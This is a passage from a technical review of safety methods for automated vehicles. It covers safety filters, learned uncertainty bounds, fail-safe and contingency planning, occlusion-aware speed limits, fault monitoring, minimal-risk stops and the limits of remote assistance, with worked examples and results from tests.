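Practical designs need further allowances. *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022) found in road tests that an automated truck's acceleration differed from the commanded acceleration, and redesigned the filter to allow for the difference. The equations also assume continuous correction, but a computer issues commands at intervals. *SC3BF* (2026) simulates a robot that updates its commands every 50 ms, so it adds 5% to the radius the robot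 must keep clear.

In closed-loop simulations, *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) added a filter to a driving network that had not finished training. Without the filter, the car hit the road boundary 29, 26, 9 and 8 times in four scenarios. With it, there were no collisions. Because the network drove so poorly, the filter had a lot to correct, and the test is little evidence of how much a filter would improve a good planner.

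### A filter on a full-size car

*Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence from an electric passenger car on a dry test area. Its safety function measures how close the car would come to the edge of its corridor in the next 12 seconds, with the best possible driving against the worst allowed disturbance. A neural network estimates this value from the shape of the corridor, the car's motion and an assumed friction coefficient. The filter then compares 129 possible commands and, from those that meet the barrier condition, chooses the one nearest to the requested command. If none meet it, the filter uses a learned recovery manoeuvre.

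A professional driver, asked to try to leave the corridor, reached 20.8 m/s and accelerations of nearly 1 g. The filter changed 84.1% of the driver's commands while the car was moving, and near the edge it often steered in the opposite direction to the driver. The car stayed in the corridor in every session. It also stayed in the corridor under an automated racing controller, although its measured acceleration differed from the model's by up to 3.2 m/s² in one direction.

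The claim has three limits. The rule applied only to the car's centre of gravity, so the wheels of a car 2 m wide could have crossed the line by about a metre. High-precision satellite positioning also kept localisation errors small. Because the safety function is a neural network's approximation, Sahin and colleagues do not claim a formal guarantee.

In their simulations, the true friction coefficient was 0.92, and the car stayed in the corridor as long as the assumed value was within about 0.10 of it. The car left the corridor in 43% of runs when the assumed value was 0.20 too high and in 40% when it was 0.20 too low. With an error of 0.30 in either direction, it left in about 90% of runs. Tests on the real car used only assumed values from 0.80 to 1.00, all within the range where the simulations predicted no failures.

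Surprisingly, assuming too little grip was also dangerous. The filter intervened as though the tyres were about to slide, and the resulting commands could take the car out of the corridor. On a more slippery surface, with a true value of 0.72, assuming too much grip was clearly worse. An assumed value of 0.92 led to failure in 73% of runs, compared with 17% for an assumed value of 0.52.

### Learning the bounds from data

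A proof based on a guessed bound can create false confidence. Benders, Köhler and colleagues (2025) raise this objection against much of their own field in *From Data to Safe Mobile Robot Navigation*, noting that researchers often make simplified assumptions about disturbances that are easy to satisfy in simulation but unrealistic in experiments. One group flew a real quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) safely but relied on additional margins of more than half a metre, chosen by rule of thumb.

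Benders and colleagues instead estimated the bounds from recorded flights of a simulated quadrotor. Their software searched for the disturbances that best explained the recordings, drew a box around them, and computed a feedback controller and a tube from that box. This took less than two hours. The computed margins were "overly conservative", so the researchers replaced them with smaller ones based on observed tracking errors. The quadrotor then stayed inside its tube and avoided an obstacle.

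Two details limit what this implies for cars. The position noise was at most 0.05 mm, far below that of any road vehicle. The recalibration also used the quadrotor's true position, which a simulator provides exactly. Benders and colleagues acknowledge that on a real robot, one of the three margin settings would have to keep its larger computed value.

Conformal prediction is a simpler way to obtain a bound from data. A developer records n errors under the conditions in which the car will drive and sorts them from smallest to largest. For a bound that covers the next error with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the developer uses the error at position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. With 99 recorded errors and a target of 95%, this is the 95th smallest. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) explains that the method makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It does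 require exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the recorded errors and the new one is equally likely.

A change in the weather can break that condition, and so can a change of planner, because other road users respond to how the car drives. The coverage is also an average over all situations. If 90% of situations are easy and the bound holds in 99% of them, it can fail in 41% of the difficult ones and still hold 95% of the time overall. Lower failure rates also require more data. A bound with a one-in-a-million failure rate needs at least 999,999 recorded errors, and with exactly that many, the bound is the largest error recorded.

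Learned bounds therefore suit frequent errors, such as tracking error and ordinary sensor noise, but they do not protect against events missing from the data, such as the van's door opening.

### What caution costs

Wide margins take up time and road space. If every car on a motorway is 4.5 m long and keeps the 40.4 m gap from the RSS example, one lane carries about 1,600 cars an hour. A 56.5 m gap reduces that to about 1,180. Sahin and colleagues found a similar trade-off in simulation when they made the filter safe for a range of 10% around the estimated friction. On unfamiliar tracks, this slowed the car by about 3% at a friction coefficient of 0.92 and by 8% at 0.6. The car stayed in the corridor with either version of the filter, so the wider bound made no visible difference to safety in those runs, but it would have protected the car if the estimate had been slightly wrong.

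Some caution comes from adding worst cases that rarely coincide. The lane example subtracts 0.2 m for tracking and 0.3 m for localisation, as if both errors always reached their limits on the same side. If the errors were independent, normally distributed and equally unlikely to exceed those limits, a combined margin of √(0.2² + 0.3²) = 0.36 m would give the same protection, and the path could move 0.39 m to either side instead of 0.25 m. But the smaller margin is unsafe if the errors share a cause, such as a bend where the tyres slip and buildings block the satellite signals.

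A controller with better information can use smaller safety margins without adding risk. In *Minimizing Conservatism in Safety-Critical Control for Input-Delayed Systems via Adaptive Delay Estimation*, Kim, Daş and colleagues (2024) start with a wide bound on the error in a truck's estimated input delay and tighten it while the truck drives. *A Game-Theoretic Predictive Control Framework with Statistical Collision Avoidance Constraints* (2025) fits the uncertainty about a human driver's acceleration to real driving data, so an overtaking car has more permissible plans than it would under a fixed worst-case assumption.

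A filter can also be cautious because of the objective its designers gave it. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) compared three filters for small model cars over 1,000 simulated races each. The first filter had learned only to avoid danger, the second also to reach a position ahead of the opponent, and the third to reach that position and stay there.

| What the filter had learned | Safe races | Overtakes per race | Time for two laps |
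|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid danger | 98.2% | 1.0 | 111.4 s |
| Also get ahead | 56.8% | 3.6 | 116.4 s |
| Also get ahead and stay there | 98.0% | 9.6 | 97.4 s |

The first filter was more cautious than the third and often left the car stuck behind a slower opponent, but it was no safer. The second filter's results show that relaxing a filter carelessly can be far worse than leaving it cautious. The races show that a more cautious filter is not always safer, although overtaking a model car is a poor guide to what a road car should do.

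*Beyond Conservative Automated Driving in Multi-Agent Scenarios* (2026) found a similar result at junctions without traffic lights. A predictive controller with hand-written rules tended to be too cautious, and combining it with a learned policy reduced collisions by 21% and raised the success rate by 6.5%. When the researchers moved the systems to a motorway merge without retraining, both versions with the predictive controller did much better than a purely learned one, so the hand-written constraints were still useful.

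Margins can also grow until no plan satisfies them, as in the 3.5 m lane with weak feedback, but the software must still send a command. Bongard and colleagues let their controller exceed its limits on track position and acceleration, with a penalty for doing so. This keeps the car moving, but the penalty only discourages violations and no longer guarantees that the limits hold. The alternative is to keep the limits strict and have an emergency plan ready.

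## Fallback plans, monitoring and limits on where the car may drive

An emergency plan is most useful if the car has it before the emergency begins. Since the main plan could fail at any moment, some designs let the car follow it only while a safe fallback is available. Others monitor the car for signs of failure or keep it away from places where failure is likely.

### A way out of every plan

Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, describe a safety layer that checks each trajectory before the car carries it out. The planner can be of any kind, and it usually plans around the most likely movements of other road users. For each plan, the safety layer takes these steps:

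1. It computes every place that nearby road users could reach in the next few seconds without breaking traffic rules.
2. It finds the last moment on the planned trajectory at which the car could still avoid all of those places.
3. From that moment it plans a fail-safe trajectory, which brakes if braking is enough and otherwise swerves. This trajectory must end in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as standing still on the shoulder.

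If the layer cannot find a fail-safe trajectory, it rejects the plan.

Suppose a car travelling at 10 m/s is 40 m from a stationary obstacle that its planner has ignored. With braking of 4 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.3 s, the values in Pek and Althoff's tests, it needs 15.5 m to stop. It can therefore follow the faulty plan for another 24.5 m before the fail-safe trajectory has to begin.

An induction argument extends safety from one cycle to the next. The car starts at a standstill, which counts as safe. Suppose it is later following a verified trajectory with a fail-safe ending. If the layer verifies a new plan in the next cycle, the car switches to that plan, which has its own fail-safe ending. If not, the car stays on the old trajectory and, if necessary, carries out its ending, which the layer has already checked against every legal movement. Either way, the car has a safe way out,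 so the same argument applies to the following cycle.

The proof depends on several assumptions, including that the sensors detect every road user who comes into view and that the car brakes as expected. The layer computes no reachable places for a pedestrian the sensors miss. If the road in the example allowed braking at only 3 m/s², the car would need 19.7 m to stop and would hit the obstacle at 5 m/s. Starting the fail-safe trajectory as late as possible avoids needless braking, but it leaves no spare distance if the car brakes less sharply than expected.

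The proof also assumes that other road users behave legally and within set limits. In the tests, pedestrians were assumed to move at no more than 2 m/s, which a running child easily exceeds. In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff predict a wider range of behaviour for any road user who breaks a rule. But the car's fail-safe trajectory at that moment may still depend on that road user obeying the rule.

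When the car stays in its lane, Pek and Althoff's planner ignores vehicles behind it, because traffic rules require them to keep their distance. If the car brakes hard in front of a tailgater, it may be hit without being at fault. As with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the guarantee is only that the car will not cause a crash. In their review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also warn that a fail-safe manoeuvre can lead to a collision when others do not behave as modelled.

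The design offers some protection against computer faults. Pek, Koschi and Althoff store the latest verified trajectory in a separate, redundant memory, so the car can still follow it if the computer stops producing new ones.

### Tests with a BMW

Pek and Althoff ran 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7 Series without a collision. In one, they used a deliberately bad planner that chose random speeds and made the car weave from side to side. The car accelerated to about 10 m/s towards a foam dummy vehicle, and the safety layer stopped it just before the dummy. In another, a simulated vehicle cut in and braked hard, and the real car swerved onto the shoulder with a sideways acceleration of 4.1 m/s². Checking a plan took 13 to 26 milliseconds in the three experiments they describe in detail.

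They also tested how often the layer would interfere with normal driving. A person drove the BMW four times along a 17 km route near Munich, and the researchers later ran the safety check on the recordings. On the drive with the most interventions, the layer rejected the driver's current course in 101 of 6,157 checks (1.64%). The researchers examined each case by hand.

| Reason for rejection | Checks | Researchers' verdict |
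|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Justified |
| Very uncertain data about the surroundings | 18 | Justified |
| Pedestrian suddenly entered the lane | 3 | Justified |
| Software lacked right-of-way rules | 33 | False alarm |
| Optimisation software failed | 14 | False alarm |
| Vehicle ahead left the mapped area | 7 | False alarm |

The 54 false alarms make up 0.9% of all checks, but over a drive of about 23 minutes they average one every 26 seconds. Many probably came in clusters. The longest unjustified intervention lasted 1.75 seconds and would have slowed the car by 30%. Pek and Althoff think passengers would not notice it immediately. At the route's average speed of 12.3 m/s, however, this is a deceleration of about 2.1 m/s², which a passenger or a driver close behind could well notice. Developers can fix the causes of most of the false alarms, such as the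 missing right-of-way rules.

In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020), a verification layer let a simulated car carry out only safe trajectories in critical scenes recorded in real traffic, even when the planner was unaware of other road users. This is good evidence that the layer does not depend on the planner's quality, but the study did not test whether real sensors detect everyone on the road. It also gives no detection rate, because nobody knows how many dangerous situations the layer accepted.

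*Lab2Car* (2024) describes a different safety wrapper for experimental planners, tested on Motional's self-driving cars. In private-track tests with a learned planner, the car slowed or stopped successfully all nine times another vehicle cut in, but only six of the eight times it was following another vehicle. Simulated reruns confirmed that the learned planner's own trajectory would have led to a collision.

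### Plans that branch

A fail-safe trajectory is a last resort, and the car may brake hard if it has to use one. Contingency planning prepares for several possible futures earlier, so the car can respond more gently. The planner computes one trajectory for each future, all with the same opening section. The car follows this shared section, then the branch that matches what happens.

In mathematical terms, the planner minimises

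Σ_b w_b J_b, with u_b(t) equal in all branches until time τ

where w_b is the weight of branch b, usually its probability, J_b is its cost and u_b is its sequence of commands. The time τ is when the car expects to be able to tell the futures apart. Each branch must also be free of collisions in its own future.

In the earlier example, the cyclist cuts in with probability 0.1, a collision costs 100 and slowing down costs 2. Suppose the car can also hold back slightly, at a cost of 0.5, and wait to see what the cyclist does. If the cyclist cuts in, the car then brakes at a further cost of 4.

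| Plan | Cost if the cyclist rides straight on | Cost if the cyclist cuts in | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Slow down now | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Hold back, then pass or brake | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.9 |

The car can wait only so long for the cyclist's intention to become clear. If it is closing on the cyclist at 5 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s² after a 0.2 s delay, it needs 3.5 m to match the cyclist's speed. From 11 m behind, it can wait 1.5 s before choosing. If the intention is still unclear by then, the car has to slow down, which brings the total cost to 2.5. Branching is therefore better than slowing at once only if the intention becomes clear in time in at least 31% of encounters.

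The planner also needs a rule for when an intention counts as clear. Zheng and colleagues use a probability of 95% as an example threshold. That would be too low here, because passing is worthwhile only if the chance of a cut-in is below 2%.

A planner that branches too late has to find a longer shared trajectory that suits every future, which makes the car overcautious, but branching too early relies on information the car may not have yet. *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (2025) therefore adjusts the branching time as the car drives. *MARC* (2023) simulated an uncooperative cut-in 100 times for each of several planners, and adjustable branching performed better than a fixed branching time.

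### Branching plans on real cars

Alsterda and Gerdes (2021), in *Contingency Model Predictive Control for Linear Time-Varying Systems*, tested a branching plan on a hazard much like the parked van's door. A two-ton automated car drove at 12 m/s past a parked car whose door might swing out at 2 m/s, by up to 1 m. The controller computed two trajectories fifty times a second, a normal one and one that avoided the door, and both began with the same steering command. With a weight of 25% on the second trajectory, the car shifted about 11 cm further from the parked car while the door was still shut. It steered around the door when it began to open.

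A simplified version of the problem shows how the weight affects this early movement. Suppose an obstacle N steps ahead may force the car to move sideways by a distance y, and the cost is the sum of the squared sideways steps. If P is the weight on the emergency, the best first step is

u₀ = yP/(P + N − 1)

For an obstacle 10 steps ahead and a distance of 1 m, the first step is 10 cm if the weight P is 100%, 2.7 cm if it is 25% and zero if it is 0. The car can avoid the obstacle in all three cases, but a low weight leaves more of the steering until later. In the door experiment, a weight of zero led to the sharpest steering and reached the limit on how fast the wheel could turn.

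A wrong estimate of how likely the door is to open therefore makes the ride worse but doesn't remove the fallback. This is an important advantage over a planner that only averages over possible outcomes, which may accept a collision if its estimated probability is low enough. The fallback depends on the door's assumed speed. If a door could open instantly, the car would have to stay clear of its whole reach from the start.

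The same approach can prepare a car for a change in grip. In *Contingency Model Predictive Control for Automated Vehicles* (2019), an automated Volkswagen GTI turned left from snow onto polished ice. An ordinary controller, which planned only for snow with a friction coefficient of 0.25, lost control of the car. The contingency controller also maintained a trajectory that would work at a coefficient of 0.10. It steered the car slightly off the intended path before the ice and kept control.

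Each experiment involved one hazard that the researchers had identified in advance. The car in the door test used no cameras or lidar to find the hazard, and its controller could steer the car but not slow it down. The results show that a real car can follow a branching plan, but a road car would also have to recognise which of the many parked car doors it passes are likely to open.

### Speed near blocked views

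Some hazards are invisible until the car is close to them. If the driving software can see a distance d along the road, it can guarantee a stop for a stationary object just out of sight only if its stopping distance is no greater than d. Setting vT + v²/(2a) equal to d and solving for the speed gives

v = √(a²T² + 2ad) − aT

where T is the delay and a is the deceleration. Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, simulated a car approaching the crest of a hill, where the visible distance shrinks to 15 m. With their values of 5 m/s² for braking and 0.2 s for delay, the formula gives a maximum speed of 11.3 m/s. At its target speed of 15 m/s, the car would need 25.5 m to stop. On a single-track road, where an oncoming driver also needs room to stop, each vehicle can use only half the visible distance and the limit falls to 7.7 m/s.

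Nyberg and colleagues compared three versions of a planner. The first accounted only for visible vehicles, kept close to its target speed and could not stop in time for a stationary vehicle beyond a crest in the road. The second had a safety filter that accounted for hidden vehicles. It drove normally for two seconds, then braked hard whether or not a vehicle was there, and accelerated rapidly again if the road was clear. The third accounted for hidden vehicles when choosing its trajectory, so it slowed smoothly before the crest and could still stop. The test used one road and assumed perfect detection of visible vehicles, but it shows why a planner should take its safety filter into account.

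Such situations occur in real traffic. Nyberg and colleagues cite three collisions between October 2023 and April 2024 in which a city bus, a delivery truck and an SUV hid another road user from a Waymo car. The injuries were minor, and the reports do not assign blame.

Someone who steps out from between parked vehicles is harder to allow for, because the car may be at any distance when they appear. One strict rule is that the car must be able to stop before the person reaches its path. If the person has to cross a gap g at speed w, they take g/w seconds. The car takes T + v/a seconds to stop, so its speed must satisfy

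v ≤ a(g/w − T)

The table gives the result for a delay of 0.2 s and braking of 7 m/s².

| Gap between parked vehicles and the car's path | Person walking at 1.4 m/s | Child running at 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 13 km/h | 3 km/h |
| 2 m | 31 km/h | 12 km/h |
| 3 m | 49 km/h | 20 km/h |

Moving a metre farther from the parked vehicles raises the permitted speed considerably, so a planner should consider the car's position in the lane as well as its speed. But a car cannot pass every parked vehicle at 3 km/h, so designers have to decide when to allow for a running child. The case for this is strongest near a school at drop-off time, as in Santa Monica. *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) handles hidden vehicles by adjusting the car's speed limit to the estimated risk in the areas it cannot see.

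A car can also use what it saw earlier. Suppose it saw an empty side street one second ago, and a bus now blocks the view. A vehicle travelling at no more than 20 m/s can have come at most 20 m into the street since then, so the car need not assume that a vehicle is waiting directly behind the bus. Nyberg and colleagues' planner tracks hidden vehicles' possible positions this way. *OcclusionCBF* (2026) applies similar reasoning to safety filters by checking a backup manoeuvre against the places hidden obstacles could reach.

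### Switching to a simpler controller

The Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001, combines a complex controller that performs well with a simple one that engineers can verify. The complex controller drives as long as the simple one could still bring the vehicle to safety. Zheng and colleagues write the switching rule as

use the complex controller if V(x) ≥ δ, otherwise use the simple one

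where V measures how far the car's state x is from the point of no return, and δ is a safety margin.

Suppose the simple controller can only brake, at 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 s. At 20 m/s, it needs 44 m to stop for an obstacle. If the software checks the distance every 0.1 s, the car can travel 2 m between checks, so the threshold for switching to the simple controller must be at least 46 m. A separate, larger threshold for switching back prevents the two controllers from alternating rapidly.

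Pek and Althoff's safety layer follows the same principle, but computes a new fallback for each situation. *Better Safe Than Sorry*, a 2024 paper on arbitration graphs, applies this to the choice of behaviours. Each behaviour, such as following a lane, must supply a fail-safe trajectory with its plan, and the software moves to a fallback layer if the check fails.

Switching to the simple controller does not help if both controllers rely on the same wrong information, such as an assumption that the road is dry when it is icy. Some fallbacks therefore use separate sensors. Zheng and colleagues describe a "Blind Safe Stop" that steers and brakes using only wheel-speed and steering-angle sensors when the vehicle has lost all external positioning. This can keep the vehicle on its last known path for a short time, but it cannot detect anyone who steps into that path.

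### Detecting that something is wrong

A switch helps only if the software recognises the problem in time. One method compares each new measurement with the earlier forecast. If the forecast of a cyclist's position has a standard deviation of 0.3 m and the cyclist is measured 1.2 m from the forecast position, the error is four standard deviations, which rarely happens by chance. In the earlier towed-pickup example, the forecast position was wrong by 2.6 m after one second. A monitor could have detected this error and made the car keep its distance, even without knowing that the pickup was being towed.

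The threshold determines the rate of false alarms. With normally distributed errors and an alarm at three standard deviations, one check in 370 gives a false alarm. At ten checks a second, that means a false alarm every 37 seconds for each road user. Requiring two alarms in a row reduces the rate to one every 3.8 hours if the errors are independent, but adds a tenth of a second of delay, in which a car at 20 m/s travels 2 m. Slow changes are harder to detect. Zheng and colleagues note that many methods assume faults are detected instantly, whereas real faults such as calibration drift are often gradual and ambiguous.

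Another kind of monitor detects inputs unlike the training data. In 2020, Andrea Stocco and colleagues tested one in a driving simulator. The monitor learned to reconstruct ordinary camera images and raised an alarm when it reconstructed new ones badly. It predicted 77% of crashes and departures from the road, up to six seconds ahead.

Unfamiliar images are an unreliable sign of danger, because some are harmless and serious errors can also occur with familiar ones. Zheng and colleagues therefore distinguish physical hazards, for which researchers can often prove guarantees, from unfamiliar inputs, for which they rely mainly on tests. One 2026 design in their review avoids abrupt switching by gradually widening the car's safety margin as the software's estimated uncertainty grows, but this margin will be too small if the software underestimates its uncertainty.

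### When stopping is not safe

The usual last resort is to stop in a minimal risk condition. Stopping is sensible when the car has lost the information or control it needs to keep driving, and when other drivers can see it and get past. On a quiet city street, a car with a failed lidar is probably safer at the kerb than in traffic.

A stationary car on a motorway is itself a hazard. A driver approaching at 30 m/s with a reaction time of 1.5 s and braking of 7.8 m/s² needs about 103 m to stop. A car stopped 60 m beyond a crest is therefore like the hidden obstacle in Nyberg and colleagues' simulation. Driving slowly to the next exit could be safer if the car's steering and sensors still work well enough. Stopping can also leave the car on a railway crossing. But moving after a collision can be worse than staying still, as it was in the Cruise crash.

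The right response to a failure depends on which parts still work. Zheng and colleagues describe a method for planning a safe stop after a power-steering failure that allows for the reduced steering force. They also cite Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which has duplicate braking and steering systems so that the car remains controllable if one fails. Duplicate systems add cost and weight, but they increase the number of places where the car can stop.

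### What remote help can do

Remote assistance suits a stationary car whose software cannot determine something about its surroundings, such as whether a road worker is waving it through. It is too slow for most emergencies. If the remote operator needs five seconds to understand a scene, a car moving at 10 m/s travels 50 m in that time.

The software also has to decide how much to trust the answer. In Austin, a remote assistant wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals. Suppose the software is 90% sure that a bus is loading children and the assistant gives the wrong answer 2% of the time. If the assistant answers "No", Bayes' rule gives a remaining probability of

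0.9 × 0.02 / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 16%

This is far too high for the car to drive on. A safer design would ask a second person or wait until the bus retracts its stop arm.

Remote help can also become a bottleneck when many cars have the same problem. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent a surge of requests to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights. Waymo said the backlog delayed some answers and added to congestion. A fleet that usually needs little help may still need many more staff on its worst day, or cars that can manage without help.

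### Narrowing the operational design domain

An operator can also keep its cars out of conditions they handle badly. Suppose 2% of a fleet's miles are in heavy rain, where the crash rate is ten times as high as elsewhere. Giving up those miles would prevent 0.2/(0.98 + 0.2), or 17%, of the fleet's crashes. The public would benefit less if the passengers drove themselves through the rain instead.

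A narrower domain can also make the assumptions behind a safety proof true. For example, a margin that allows for only small changes in grip may be reasonable if the car drives only on dry roads. Similarly, a fail-safe trajectory that ends on the shoulder requires a road with a shoulder.

Limiting where the car may drive works better for hazards the operator can identify in advance, such as snow, steep hills or a planned road closure, than for sudden or unrecorded ones. Waymo restricted its freeway driving after its cars entered closed lanes, which immediately ended their exposure to the hazard but also ended the service. A narrower restriction, on closed lanes alone, would require the cars or the map to recognise every closure, and failure to recognise closures was the original problem.

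Conditions can also change during a trip. If heavy rain begins while a car is on the road, the car needs enough grip and visibility to reach a safe stopping place, so the operator should set the limit at lighter rain than the car can handle.
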